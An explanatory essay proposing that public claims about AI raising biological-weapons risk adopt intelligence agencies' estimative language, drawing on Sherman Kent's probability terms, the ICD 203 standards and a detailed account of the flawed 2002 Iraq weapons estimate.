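# Intelligence estimative language as a model for statements about AI and biological weapons risk

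## What is estimative language, and why would anyone apply it to AI-bio claims?

Estimative language is the standardised wording that intelligence agencies use for judgments that go beyond what they know. It consists of a short list of probability terms, such as "likely" or "very unlikely", each with a stated range of odds, and a separate grade of high, moderate or low for how well the evidence supports a judgment. In the United States, a directive called ICD 203 sets the standard for all intelligence agencies. People who make public statements about artificial intelligence (AI) and biological weapons have a similar difficulty, because they must tell governments and the public how much AI systems increase a danger that nobody can measure directly, and they have no agreed scale for doing so. Whether the agencies' rules could help them depends on why the rules were adopted, what they require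 and how well they have worked.

### Kent's airfield and the "serious possibility"

Estimative language goes back largely to Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who chaired the Board of National Estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1952 to 1967. Kent's 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a briefing officer who points to a map and makes three statements about a foreign country, "the Blanks". The first is that there is a new airfield at this spot, with a 10,000-foot runway. The second is that it is almost certainly a military airfield. The third is that the Blanks could easily lengthen the runways and make the field a strategic staging base, and that it is possible, or even probable, that they will.

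The runway's length is as close to fact as intelligence gets, because a camera recorded it from a known position. The claim that the airfield is military is a judgment about something knowable that the officer does not know for sure. All the aircraft on the field are military and the buildings resemble those of known bases, which Kent thought made the claim about 90 percent certain. The statement about extending the runway is close to a guess, because the Blanks may not have decided yet, so perhaps no one alive could know the answer. Kent thought the most important passages of intelligence writing contain far more judgments and guesses than facts, because a state guards most closely what others most want to learn about it.

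Kent had learned in 1951 how badly the wording of such judgments could fail. That March, the agencies issued an estimate concluding that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his staff had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, who had agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20 in favour of an attack.

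The writers' failure to understand one another troubled Kent more than their failure to make the reader understand them. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in its series, and he wondered whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on its meaning. The story is Kent's recollection, thirteen years later, of one phrase, so it cannot show how often such misunderstandings happen. It does show that experts can sign a sentence in good faith while interpreting it in opposite ways, and not notice until someone asks for a number.

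### Kent's table, and the people who disliked it

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but gave that up because the evidence in intelligence work was too rough for such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. On their second attempt, they started from the numbers and used five grades between certainty and impossibility.

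| Chance | Give or take about | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | Certainty |
| 93% | 6% | Almost certain |
| 75% | 12% | Probable |
| 50% | 10% | Chances about even |
| 30% | 10% | Probably not |
| 7% | 5% | Almost certainly not |
| 0% | – | Impossibility |

The table's ranges leave gaps, so it has no phrase for a 15 percent chance, which falls between "almost certainly not" and "probably not". Kent explained that when an estimate calls an event unlikely, the reader should still allow about one chance in four that it will happen. He also saw that a low grade can mislead when the stakes are high. A 30 percent chance of something grave is highly significant, but "improbable" makes it sound easy to dismiss. His only remedy was to describe such cases in a few more words.

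Kent had a separate rule for "possible". Any of ten horses in a race can possibly win, he wrote, even the one with three legs, so the word doesn't indicate any odds. He wanted to reserve it for important matters that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds can't be estimated from the evidence, and to use it without modifiers. "Serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" broke this rule because the adjectives hint at odds that the writer hasn't committed to. He also distrusted "apparently", "suggests" and "reportedly", which let a writer pass on a judgment without taking responsibility for it.

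Kent called the colleagues who resisted him "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets held that a writer on speculative matters can hope to convey only a general sense, and that phrases like "may well" add a flavour that would otherwise be lost. One told him that he was giving language a bogus precision. Kent answered that such phrases imply odds that the writer lacks the nerve to state. He admitted that the poets had one telling point. There are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and such readers will miss the precise meaning however hard the writer works to convey it. That is an empirical claim, and it remains the most serious objection to any fixed vocabulary.

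Sherman Kent lost the argument at the time. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and on a chart at the back of every estimate, and instead pestered his associates, which he called a guerrilla strategy.

### Estimates and their key judgments

The documents at issue were National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the most authoritative joint assessments that the US intelligence agencies produce. Sherman Kent described estimating as "what you do when you do not know." The form dates from 1950. According to the introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), a collection of Kent's essays published by the CIA, the agency's first analytical office did not foresee North Korea's invasion of the South that June, and President Truman brought in a new director to overhaul the agency. The new director set up an Office of National Estimates. Its staff drafted each estimate from the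 agencies' written contributions, specialists from across the agencies revised the draft, and a committee of the agencies gave final approval. An agency that disagreed could record its dissent.

An estimate's key judgments are its main conclusions. They now appear at the front, and many busy readers stop there. In the Yugoslav estimate, the key judgment was the sentence containing "serious possibility", in the last paragraph of the conclusions. So the Board had no common view of what the estimate's most important wording meant.

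Careful wording does not make a judgment correct. In September 1962 Kent's office produced a special estimate arguing that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba. The United States discovered the missiles only because the Director of Central Intelligence, John McCone, set aside his analysts' advice and pressed for reconnaissance flights. Kent could later use the error as a lesson for other analysts because his office had made a claim that events could contradict.

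### Likelihood and confidence

Kent's table deals with likelihood, or how probable an event is. Modern practice adds a confidence level, which grades how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgment. Suppose two people each put the chance that tomorrow's 8:15 bus will be late at 75 percent. One has caught that bus every weekday for five years. The other arrived in town yesterday and overheard a complaint about it. The commuter can have high confidence in her estimate, but the visitor has grounds only for low confidence in his. If the bus then comes on time, she should barely change her estimate, while he should be ready to abandon his.

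The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence also bases confidence levels on the quality of the evidence. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces its definitions. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher grade. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or from questionable sources. The office adds that high-confidence judgments are not facts and may be wrong.

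Even analysts have trouble separating confidence from likelihood. According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff, this is because ICD 203 requires a confidence level without defining one, so agencies drew the line between the two in different places. The directive grew out of a 2004 reform law that, according to a Belfer Center (2024) report, drew on the inquiries into the September 11 attacks and into weapons of mass destruction.

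The distinction between likelihood and confidence matters most for rare and terrible events. A judgment of "very unlikely" made with high confidence is a reason to turn to other dangers, but the same judgment made with low confidence means the writer has seen little evidence, and it may be a reason to look for more.

### What people claim about AI and biological weapons

An AI-bio claim is a public statement about whether, or how much, AI raises the risk of biological weapons. Most such claims depend on uplift, which is how much better a person can do a task with an AI system than without it. Zhang and colleagues, in a paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, asked whether language models let novices "perform better than with internet-only resources", which is a stricter test than whether the models can answer biology questions. Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled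 trial in which one group has the model and another does not.

The word "uplift" covers several quantities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a 2026 proposal for common danger levels across AI developers, describes large uplift in access to information, substantial uplift in design work, and low and uncertain uplift across the full chain of steps an attack would need. On those findings, "AI gives uplift" is true for access to information but doubtful for carrying out an attack.

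AI developers build uplift into their safety policies through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. One developer sets its threshold at "material uplift", beyond what public sources and tools provide, that would let a non-expert reliably make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, quotes this threshold and objects that the developer never specifies how much uplift counts as material. It gives the policy 25 percent on whether its thresholds are quantitative.

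Security officials, policy researchers and newsletter writers make AI-bio claims, as well as developers. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said that AI's potential effect on bioweapons was the misuse to which he attached most weight, though it had not yet happened, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. Researchers at policy institutes go further. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that current models already raise the risk, and that safety assessments give false comfort when they assume that making a weapon requires hands-on skill that no text can teach. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* is more sceptical, and complains that advocates of controls often fail to explain how AI would make it so much easier for untrained people to create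 a new bioweapon.

### The charge of vagueness

Critics object less that the alarming claims are false than that they can't be tested. *Propaganda or Science* argues that if language models raise the risk of bioterrorism, there should be evidence that they supply information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and evidence that the lack of this information is what holds attackers back. No experiment could refute a claim that implies neither. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research literature and reached a related conclusion, finding studies that were "nascent, often speculative in nature". Its evidence predates today's models, but its demand for a sound account of the threat and a sound way to test it still applies. Vague terms add to the problem. A researcher interviewed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* said, "AI bio is not one thing, and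 biorisk is not one thing."

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic put stronger safeguards around its model Claude Opus 4. Its Frontier Red Team later explained in a post that the company "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic science and engineering backgrounds who tried to develop CBRN weapons. That statement would be true whether the company's staff put the chance of such uplift at 5 percent or 60 percent. Readers also can't tell whether it expresses a judgment of likelihood, because the evidence pointed towards uplift, or a lack of confidence, because the evidence had become too weak to exclude it.

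The phrase can be defended as a reason for precaution. Anthropic called the decision precautionary, and a company deciding whether to switch on safeguards may need to know only that it cannot exclude the danger. Kent's unmodified "possible" serves the same purpose. But a legislator who reads the phrase as an estimate cannot tell what odds it implies, as the Policy Planning chairman could not in 1951, and has nobody at hand to ask.

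A reassuring claim such as "no significant uplift" is as hard to refute as "serious risk" when the writer names no actor, task or size of effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which draws on experts the federation brought together in June 2025, advises policymakers not to assume that impressive model outputs translate into real capability, or that today's practical obstacles will remain.

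Some work does produce numbers that another expert can dispute. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how particular AI capabilities would change the risk, using a model with six parameters for the stages of an attack. It draws on case studies, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a similar but general method, which first specifies the attackers and how successful they would be without AI, then asks experts how much AI adds.

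### What the proposal amounts to

The proposal is to apply intelligence agencies' rules for estimative language to AI-bio claims. A writer would give the main judgment first, using a probability term with a published range, and state a confidence level separately. The writer would also declare any linchpin assumption, meaning one that would invalidate the judgment if it were wrong. An example is the belief that hands-on skill will keep amateurs out, which Brent and McKelvey challenge. Writers could follow these rules without new biological research, but they would have to state how strong they think the existing evidence is, and Kent noticed that people find many ways to put that off.

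Kent's airfield example applies fairly well to claims about AI and biological weapons. A model's score on a virology test is like the length of the runway, which the tester can report as fact. Whether the model would help a novice in a laboratory is like the airfield's purpose, which is knowable in principle but is currently a matter of judgment. Whether anyone will try to make a biological weapon, and when, is like the Blanks' plans for the runway. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* similarly separates the established fact that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a bioweapons project on its own from what it calls a serious but prospective risk.

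Nobody seems to have published a scheme that applies ICD 203 to AI-bio claims, though several papers have adapted the directive for related purposes. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) suggests a standard sentence for reporting an AI system's results, with slots for a probability, the sources and a confidence figure. Because the confidence figure is a percentage, readers could easily mistake it for a second probability. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) turns the directive's standards into a scorecard for AI systems. The closest example in biology is the RAND Corporation's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), which adapts a five-point scale of probability and impact from US intelligence standards to decide whether RAND should publish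 research findings that could help someone do harm.

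## What went wrong in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons?

The rules that the proposal would borrow took their present form after US intelligence agencies got one estimate badly wrong. In October 2002, less than six months before the United States invaded Iraq, the agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion, the Bush administration set up the Iraq Survey Group, about 1,500 people, to find the weapons, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s and had not tried to restart its nuclear program.

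The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the estimate with the intelligence its writers had at the time. Committee staff tried to ignore postwar discoveries until they had finished. The Silberman-Robb commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a report by a panel that President Bush appointed, made the same comparison and also checked each judgment against what the Survey Group found. An estimate can be well reasoned and still wrong, or right by luck, but the 2002 estimate failed both tests.

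The agencies wrote the estimate in less than three weeks, although one typically takes three to six months. Members of the Senate committee asked for it in September 2002, and the agencies approved the text on 1 October. The drafters took much of the language from existing papers and sent nothing to outside reviewers. A senior official of the council in charge told the committee's staff that outside reviewers would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held different views. But two government departments disagreed with the majority about the nuclear evidence.

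### The judgments on biology

The White House released the estimate's key judgments in July 2003, and the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints them. Their second sentence begins "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". In earlier estimates, the agencies had said only that Iraq could have biological weapons, and in December 2000 they had written that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced any agent. A CIA analyst later told the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff that the sentence should have started with "we assess".

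In the 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that "all key aspects" of Iraq's offensive biological weapons program, meaning research, production and weaponization, "are active", and that most elements were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. The underlying intelligence showed that Iraq was renovating facilities previously linked to the weapons program and doing research that could have military uses, but few reports connected this activity to weapons. The Iraq Survey Group judged that the program had effectively ended as a large-scale effort in 1996, when UN inspectors supervised the destruction of a plant at Al-Hakam. Iraq's intelligence service continued small-scale work after that, but the group found no direct evidence of work for military purposes.

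In the 2002 estimate, the agencies put the chances that smallpox was part of Iraq's program at "even". This was the judgment closest to what Sherman Kent had wanted, since "chances about even" was one of his grades. The agencies had first used the phrase about Iraq and smallpox in a December 2001 paper, where they added that credible evidence was limited. A chart in that paper rated the likelihood as "medium", defined as 40 to 60 percent, and separately rated the quality of information as "poor". Ten months later, the estimate's key judgments repeated the odds but left out the rating of the evidence, so a reader could not tell whether the agencies had good reports pointing both ways or hardly any reports at all.

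The writers also stated that Iraq "probably has developed genetically engineered BW [biological warfare] agents". The key judgments give no reason for the claim, and the list of confidence levels at the end does not cover it. According to the Silberman-Robb commission, the Survey Group concluded that Iraq had done no research on biological agents since it destroyed its stocks.

The estimate stated without a hedge that "Baghdad has mobile facilities for producing bacterial and toxin BW agents". The next sentence said that within three to six months these units "probably could produce" as much agent as Iraq had made in all the years before the Gulf War. The hedge applied only to the output of the factories, and their existence was asserted as fact. The body of the estimate gave a range of 14 to 26 weeks for this if all seven units were running, and such exact figures must have made the factories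 seem more real. The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had or was developing production systems on trucks or railway wagons. Two trailers that coalition forces captured in 2003 were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

### The confidence list

The agencies were wrong about most of the other weapons too. They judged that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and nerve agents and had probably stocked between 100 and 500 metric tons, although they said they had "little specific information" on the stockpile. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for 81-millimetre rockets. The agencies were right that Iraq's missiles exceeded the range that the United Nations allowed.

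At the end of the key judgments, the writers graded eight items by confidence.

| Confidence | Item in the estimate | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| High | Iraq is continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs | Wrong on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; right on missiles |
| High | The agencies are not detecting portions of these programs | No hidden weapons programs of the kind they had in mind, only small covert laboratories, mainly for intelligence operations |
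| High | Iraq possesses banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles | Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks; it did have the missiles |
| High | Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within months to a year of getting enough fissile material | Untested; enrichment work had essentially ended in 1991 and the ability to resume it had decayed |
| Moderate | Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Right that Iraq had none; the forecast assumed a program that did not exist |
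| Low | When Saddam Hussein would use weapons of mass destruction | Iraq had no substantial stocks to use |
| Low | Whether he would mount clandestine attacks on the United States | Iraq had no biological weapons, which the agencies thought the likeliest means |
| Low | Whether in desperation he would share weapons with al-Qa'ida | Iraq had no substantial stocks to share |

The estimate gave four weapons programs a single grade of high confidence. Readers could not tell from it that the intelligence on missiles was sound while the intelligence on biological weapons came largely from one man. The low-confidence entries were written as questions, so readers could see that the agencies did not know the answers but not which answers they favoured.

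The agencies had high confidence about which weapons Saddam Hussein had, but low confidence about what he would do. Kent drew a similar line between judgments and guesses, but analysts may have almost no evidence about a fact that is knowable in principle. According to the Senate committee, most of what the analysts knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before 1991.

### Curveball

Nearly all the agencies' information on mobile biological facilities came from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed "Curveball". A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to let American officers do so. It passed its notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collected reports from human sources for the Pentagon. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Service sent almost 100 of his reports to the other agencies. Curveball said that factories on trailers had started making biological agents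 as early as 1997, and that an accident in 1998 had killed twelve workers.

Nobody took responsibility for checking whether the source known as Curveball was honest. Defense HUMINT officials told the Silberman-Robb commission that they were merely a "conduit" and that validating a source was the analysts' job. The analysts could check only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. They found that it was, and American contractors reproduced his design and confirmed that it worked, but an engineer who was making the story up could have passed the same tests.

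The CIA received warnings about Curveball for more than two years. The only American official who met him before the war, in May 2000, found that he had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service handling him had claimed that he spoke none. By early 2001 that service was reporting that he was "out of control". In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of his reporting. That autumn a representative of the handling service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator and that talking to him would be a waste of time. The division chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed that the agencies had other sources.

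In December one of the division's officers argued at a CIA meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball. A biological weapons analyst defended him just as strongly and seems to have won. The division chief says he later warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, and the director, George Tenet, before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. McLaughlin and Tenet dispute this. The commission concluded that the criticism became milder as people wrote it down and passed it up the chain of command. It found no evidence that anyone passed the criticism on to Powell, who relied on Curveball's claims in his speech.

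After the war, Curveball's former colleagues said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time of the accident he claimed to have witnessed. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reporting that May.

### Repetition that looked like corroboration

The estimate attributed its claim about mobile factories to "multiple" sources. There were three besides Curveball, and each had supplied a single report. One took back his claims in October 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. That report was about research laboratories and did not mention production.

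Analysts thought that satellite images also supported Curveball's account, because they showed buildings where he said they were. This proved that he knew the sites, but he could have known them without knowing of any weapons there. An analyst at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) told the Senate committee's staff that without Curveball one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile program and was seeking components.

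A hundred reports from one man are only as reliable as he is, but they seem more reliable to someone who receives them over twenty months. The commission noticed the same effect in the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence summary the president receives each morning. A steady series of articles on one subject gave the impression of mounting confirmation, even when they all came from the same source.

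### Why analysts believed him

Analysts had good reason to expect hidden weapons, because Iraq had deceived them before. Before the Gulf War, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995, after UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence of suspicious imports and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted making 30,165 litres and filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agent. Its nuclear program had also been further along than almost anyone expected. When UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the agencies lost their best source of information.

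The Silberman-Robb commission accepted that hidden weapons were a reasonable hypothesis, but objected that analysts came to presume the weapons existed and were in effect asking for evidence that they did not. The Senate Intelligence Committee called the result "group think" and found it among collectors and managers as well as analysts. Collectors were told to find out how many weapons Iraq had and where, but never whether it had any. Analysts assumed that sources who denied the programs were lying or ignorant. They treated Iraq's use of front companies as a sign of guilt, although Iraq also used them to buy ordinary goods. The agencies had formal methods for challenging a shared assumption, such as appointing a team to argue the opposite case, but the committee found no sign that they used them.

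Analysts explained away contrary evidence as Iraqi deception. Curveball said the mobile factories were at a site where imagery showed a wall across the trailers' route. Two foreign services pointed this out in 2001, but analysts speculated that the wall was temporary and meant to fool American satellites. The aluminium tubes had exactly the dimensions and material of tubes for rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts called Iraq's explanation a cover story. A CIA memorandum to a senior policymaker argued that "years of fruitless searches" for the mobile units by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". On that reasoning, the program was confirmed whether or not inspectors found the trucks, so the search could not test whether it existed.

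### Layering

The committee used the word "layering" for building one judgment on another without passing on the doubts about the first. Its main example was the judgment that Iraq had resumed producing chemical weapons and had as much as 500 tons in stock. That judgment rested largely on an assessment that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That assessment rested largely on another, that the presence of a particular kind of tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) notes that such trucks could also be there in case of fire.

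If each of the three steps had a 75 percent chance of being right, given the step before it, the chance that all three were right would be 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 percent. The analysts stated no such figures, but 75 percent is what Kent meant by "probable". A chain of probable steps can thus lead to a conclusion that is more likely to be false than true, unless something else supports it. The judgment that all key aspects of the biological program were active had the same defect, because it depended mainly on the mobile factories, and the evidence for those depended on Curveball.

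Readers of the estimate could not see this, and the committee complained more broadly that the writers presented their judgments as facts. When the writers did admit uncertainty, they tended to imply that the truth was worse than the estimate. They wrote that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts because of its "vigorous denial and deception", but did not mention that they might be seeing little because little was there. They also called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy. The Defense Intelligence Agency had been more careful a month earlier. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the agency noted in a September 2002 study that it lacked reliable information on whether Iraq was producing and stockpiling chemical weapons.

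### The public version

The government's public account expressed even less of the agencies' doubt. In the same month, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) presented an unclassified version of the estimate, which a senator had requested to help Americans better understand the issue. Its key judgments closely follow the classified ones, with some revealing changes.

| Subject | Classified key judgments | Public key judgments |
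|---|---|---|
| Weapons programs overall | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Gaps in knowledge | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | The line is missing; "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| Biological program | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
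| Drones | Probably for biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees and explains why | "Most analysts believe" so |
| Nuclear program | INR dissents at length; the Department of Energy dissents on the tubes | "Most analysts assess" that Iraq is rebuilding it |
| Confidence levels | Eight graded items | None |

Without the words "we judge", the public had no way to tell the agencies' inferences from their observations. The phrase "most analysts" shows that someone disagreed, but not that the doubters about the tubes included the Energy Department's technical experts, or that the doubters about the drones were the Air Force's own intelligence staff. In the body of the public paper, the CIA acknowledged gaps, but wrote that specific information on many aspects of the programs "is yet to be uncovered", which implies that there was something to uncover.

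The public version was more cautious than the classified key judgments in one place. It described Iraq as having "pursued" a mobile capability to research and produce biological agents, while the key judgments stated that Iraq had one. The wording of any one sentence may reflect concern for secrecy as much as emphasis. Still, before the war, only readers with a security clearance could have learned that the agencies had graded their own confidence.

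### The State Department's dissent

INR agreed with the other agencies that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep and acquire the means to build them, but it did not agree that he had restarted a full program. Its analysts wrote that Iraq might be doing so, but they considered the available evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment". They therefore declined to guess when such an effort had begun or predict when Iraq could have a weapon.

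The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, separated its belief that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons from what it had seen Iraq do. It refused to predict when Iraq would complete a weapons program that it had not detected, while the majority predicted 2007 to 2009. INR also gave reasons that other analysts could check for doubting that Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for centrifuges. Iraq was buying the tubes in very large quantities, testing them in ways that did not fit centrifuges, and making unusually little effort to hide the purchases. INR also called the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", and documents behind that claim turned out to be forged.

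INR's dissent is an imperfect model. Its view that Iraq was making a limited effort still went further than the Survey Group's findings would support. INR also did not dissent on biology. Officials and analysts told the Senate committee's staff that no agency had seriously disputed the biological judgments, so the bureau that was most careful about the tubes also accepted the claim about mobile factories.

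### The defence, and the dispute over pressure

McLaughlin, by then acting Director of Central Intelligence, conceded in July 2004 that the key judgments lacked adequate qualifications. But according to Kerr, he argued that anyone who read the whole estimate would have found "ample material for serious debate". That argument has some merit for the nuclear program, where INR set out its case in detail, but it is weaker for biology. The body of the estimate did not repeat the unqualified statement that Iraq had biological weapons. However, the writers called Curveball credible in the body, and the Senate committee found that many uncertainties from earlier papers were missing there too. Many readers also stop at the key judgments, which were the worst part of the document.

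Defenders also point out that other countries' services made the same mistake. The Silberman-Robb commission agreed, and added that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt programs and destroy stocks. It thought the agencies could not have got everything right, but should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know. On the mobile factories, though, agreement among services was poor evidence, because some of them were relying on the same source, Curveball. A CIA memorandum records a 2001 meeting at which several services together judged his core reporting reliable.

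Whether political pressure shaped the estimate is still disputed. Both inquiries found no evidence that it did, and the commission reported that analysts universally denied having changed a judgment because of it. Three Democratic senators on the committee disagreed. According to Kerr, they argued that officials pressured analysts by announcing conclusions before the estimate existed and by repeatedly asking them to revise their work. Vice President Dick Cheney had already said publicly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. But Congress, not the White House, asked for the estimate.

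These positions are closer than they look, since analysts can sincerely deny that anyone pressured them and still know which answer would be unwelcome. The Department of Energy doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges but accepted, on weak evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Its analyst told the commission that there had been no pressure, direct or indirect. He also conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding. The commission published that admission but attributed the errors to a shortage of intelligence and poor analysis.

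## What do the US analytic standards require of a judgment?

In response to the intelligence failures of September 11 and Iraq, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. The act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies, and section 1019 ordered the director to make someone responsible for the quality of analysis. The U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* requires that official to ensure that finished reports are timely, objective, independent of politics and informed by all available sources, and that their writers use proper tradecraft, meaning sound working methods. The official must also review reports regularly, and each review should consider whether the writers described how reliable their sources are, expressed their uncertainty or confidence properly,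 separated intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, and included alternative analyses where appropriate.

The requirement on uncertainty has the clearest link to Iraq. A National Intelligence University research note released by ODNI (2024) attributes it to the September 11 attacks and the 2002 estimate. The note lists that estimate among those that used confidence levels without explaining them. Most of the other requirements were older. Thomas Fingar, who led the reform of analysis from 2005 to 2008, recalls in *From Mandate to Results* (2024) that the requirements mostly repackaged methods analysts already used, consciously or not. He writes that the agencies resented the law for blaming every analyst for the failings of a few.

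In June 2007 the director, Mike McConnell, turned the law's requirements into Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It required analysts to state "the level of confidence in analytic judgments" and explain the basis for it, but it did not define the levels. Senior officials complained that they could not follow the confidence statements. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director, ordered analysts to put probability and confidence in separate statements in the President's Daily Brief and in papers by the National Intelligence Council, which produces the National Intelligence Estimates. On 2 January 2015 James Clapper, then the director, signed a revised directive that replaced Cardillo's rules.

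That revision, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), is still in force. ODNI has since amended its provisions on training and on the official who hears analysts' complaints, but the rules for judgments are the same as in the version Clapper signed. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed no successor in July 2026.

### The seven bands

Analysts who express a probability must use one of two sets of terms, each with seven grades.

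| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets of probability terms. Analysts who do must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

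These bands have no gaps between them, unlike the grades in Sherman Kent's table, but they differ in width. "Unlikely" covers 20 to 45 percent, while the bands at each end are only four points wide. The scale stops at 1 and 99 percent, so it has no term for a chance of one in a thousand. That rarely matters for an election forecast, but it can matter a great deal for an event that might kill millions of people.

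The directive does not require analysts to print the percentages beside the words. It also sets no rule for "may", "could" or "possible", so the problem Kent fought over remains. The table does not apply when an analyst writes that a country "could" attack, because "could" is not a term of likelihood.

Britain has a similar scale, called the probability yardstick. It comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for analytic standards across the UK government.

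| British term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% and above |

The British scale has gaps, like Kent's, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22 percent has to choose between the terms on either side. The two countries also use some of the same words for different odds. A 42 percent chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the American one, and a reader who sees either phrase without its scale could easily misjudge the odds. Kent objected to phrases like "realistic possibility" that attach an adjective to "possibility", although the British scale at least defines this one numerically.

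### Confidence in a separate sentence

Under the 2015 directive, analysts who use a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. The judgment about smallpox in the 2002 Iraq estimate shows why. The agencies put the odds at even, and an earlier paper had rated the information behind them as poor. An analyst might try to combine the two:

> *Wrong:* We judge with low confidence that there is a roughly even chance that smallpox is part of Iraq's offensive program.

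A reader could take "low confidence" to mean that the chance is really less than even. Two sentences prevent this:

> *Right:* There is a roughly even chance that smallpox is part of Iraq's offensive program. We have low confidence in this judgment because credible evidence is limited.

Confidence levels are optional, and the directive still does not define high, moderate or low. It lets analysts base their confidence on their logic, the quantity and quality of their sources, and how well they understand the topic.

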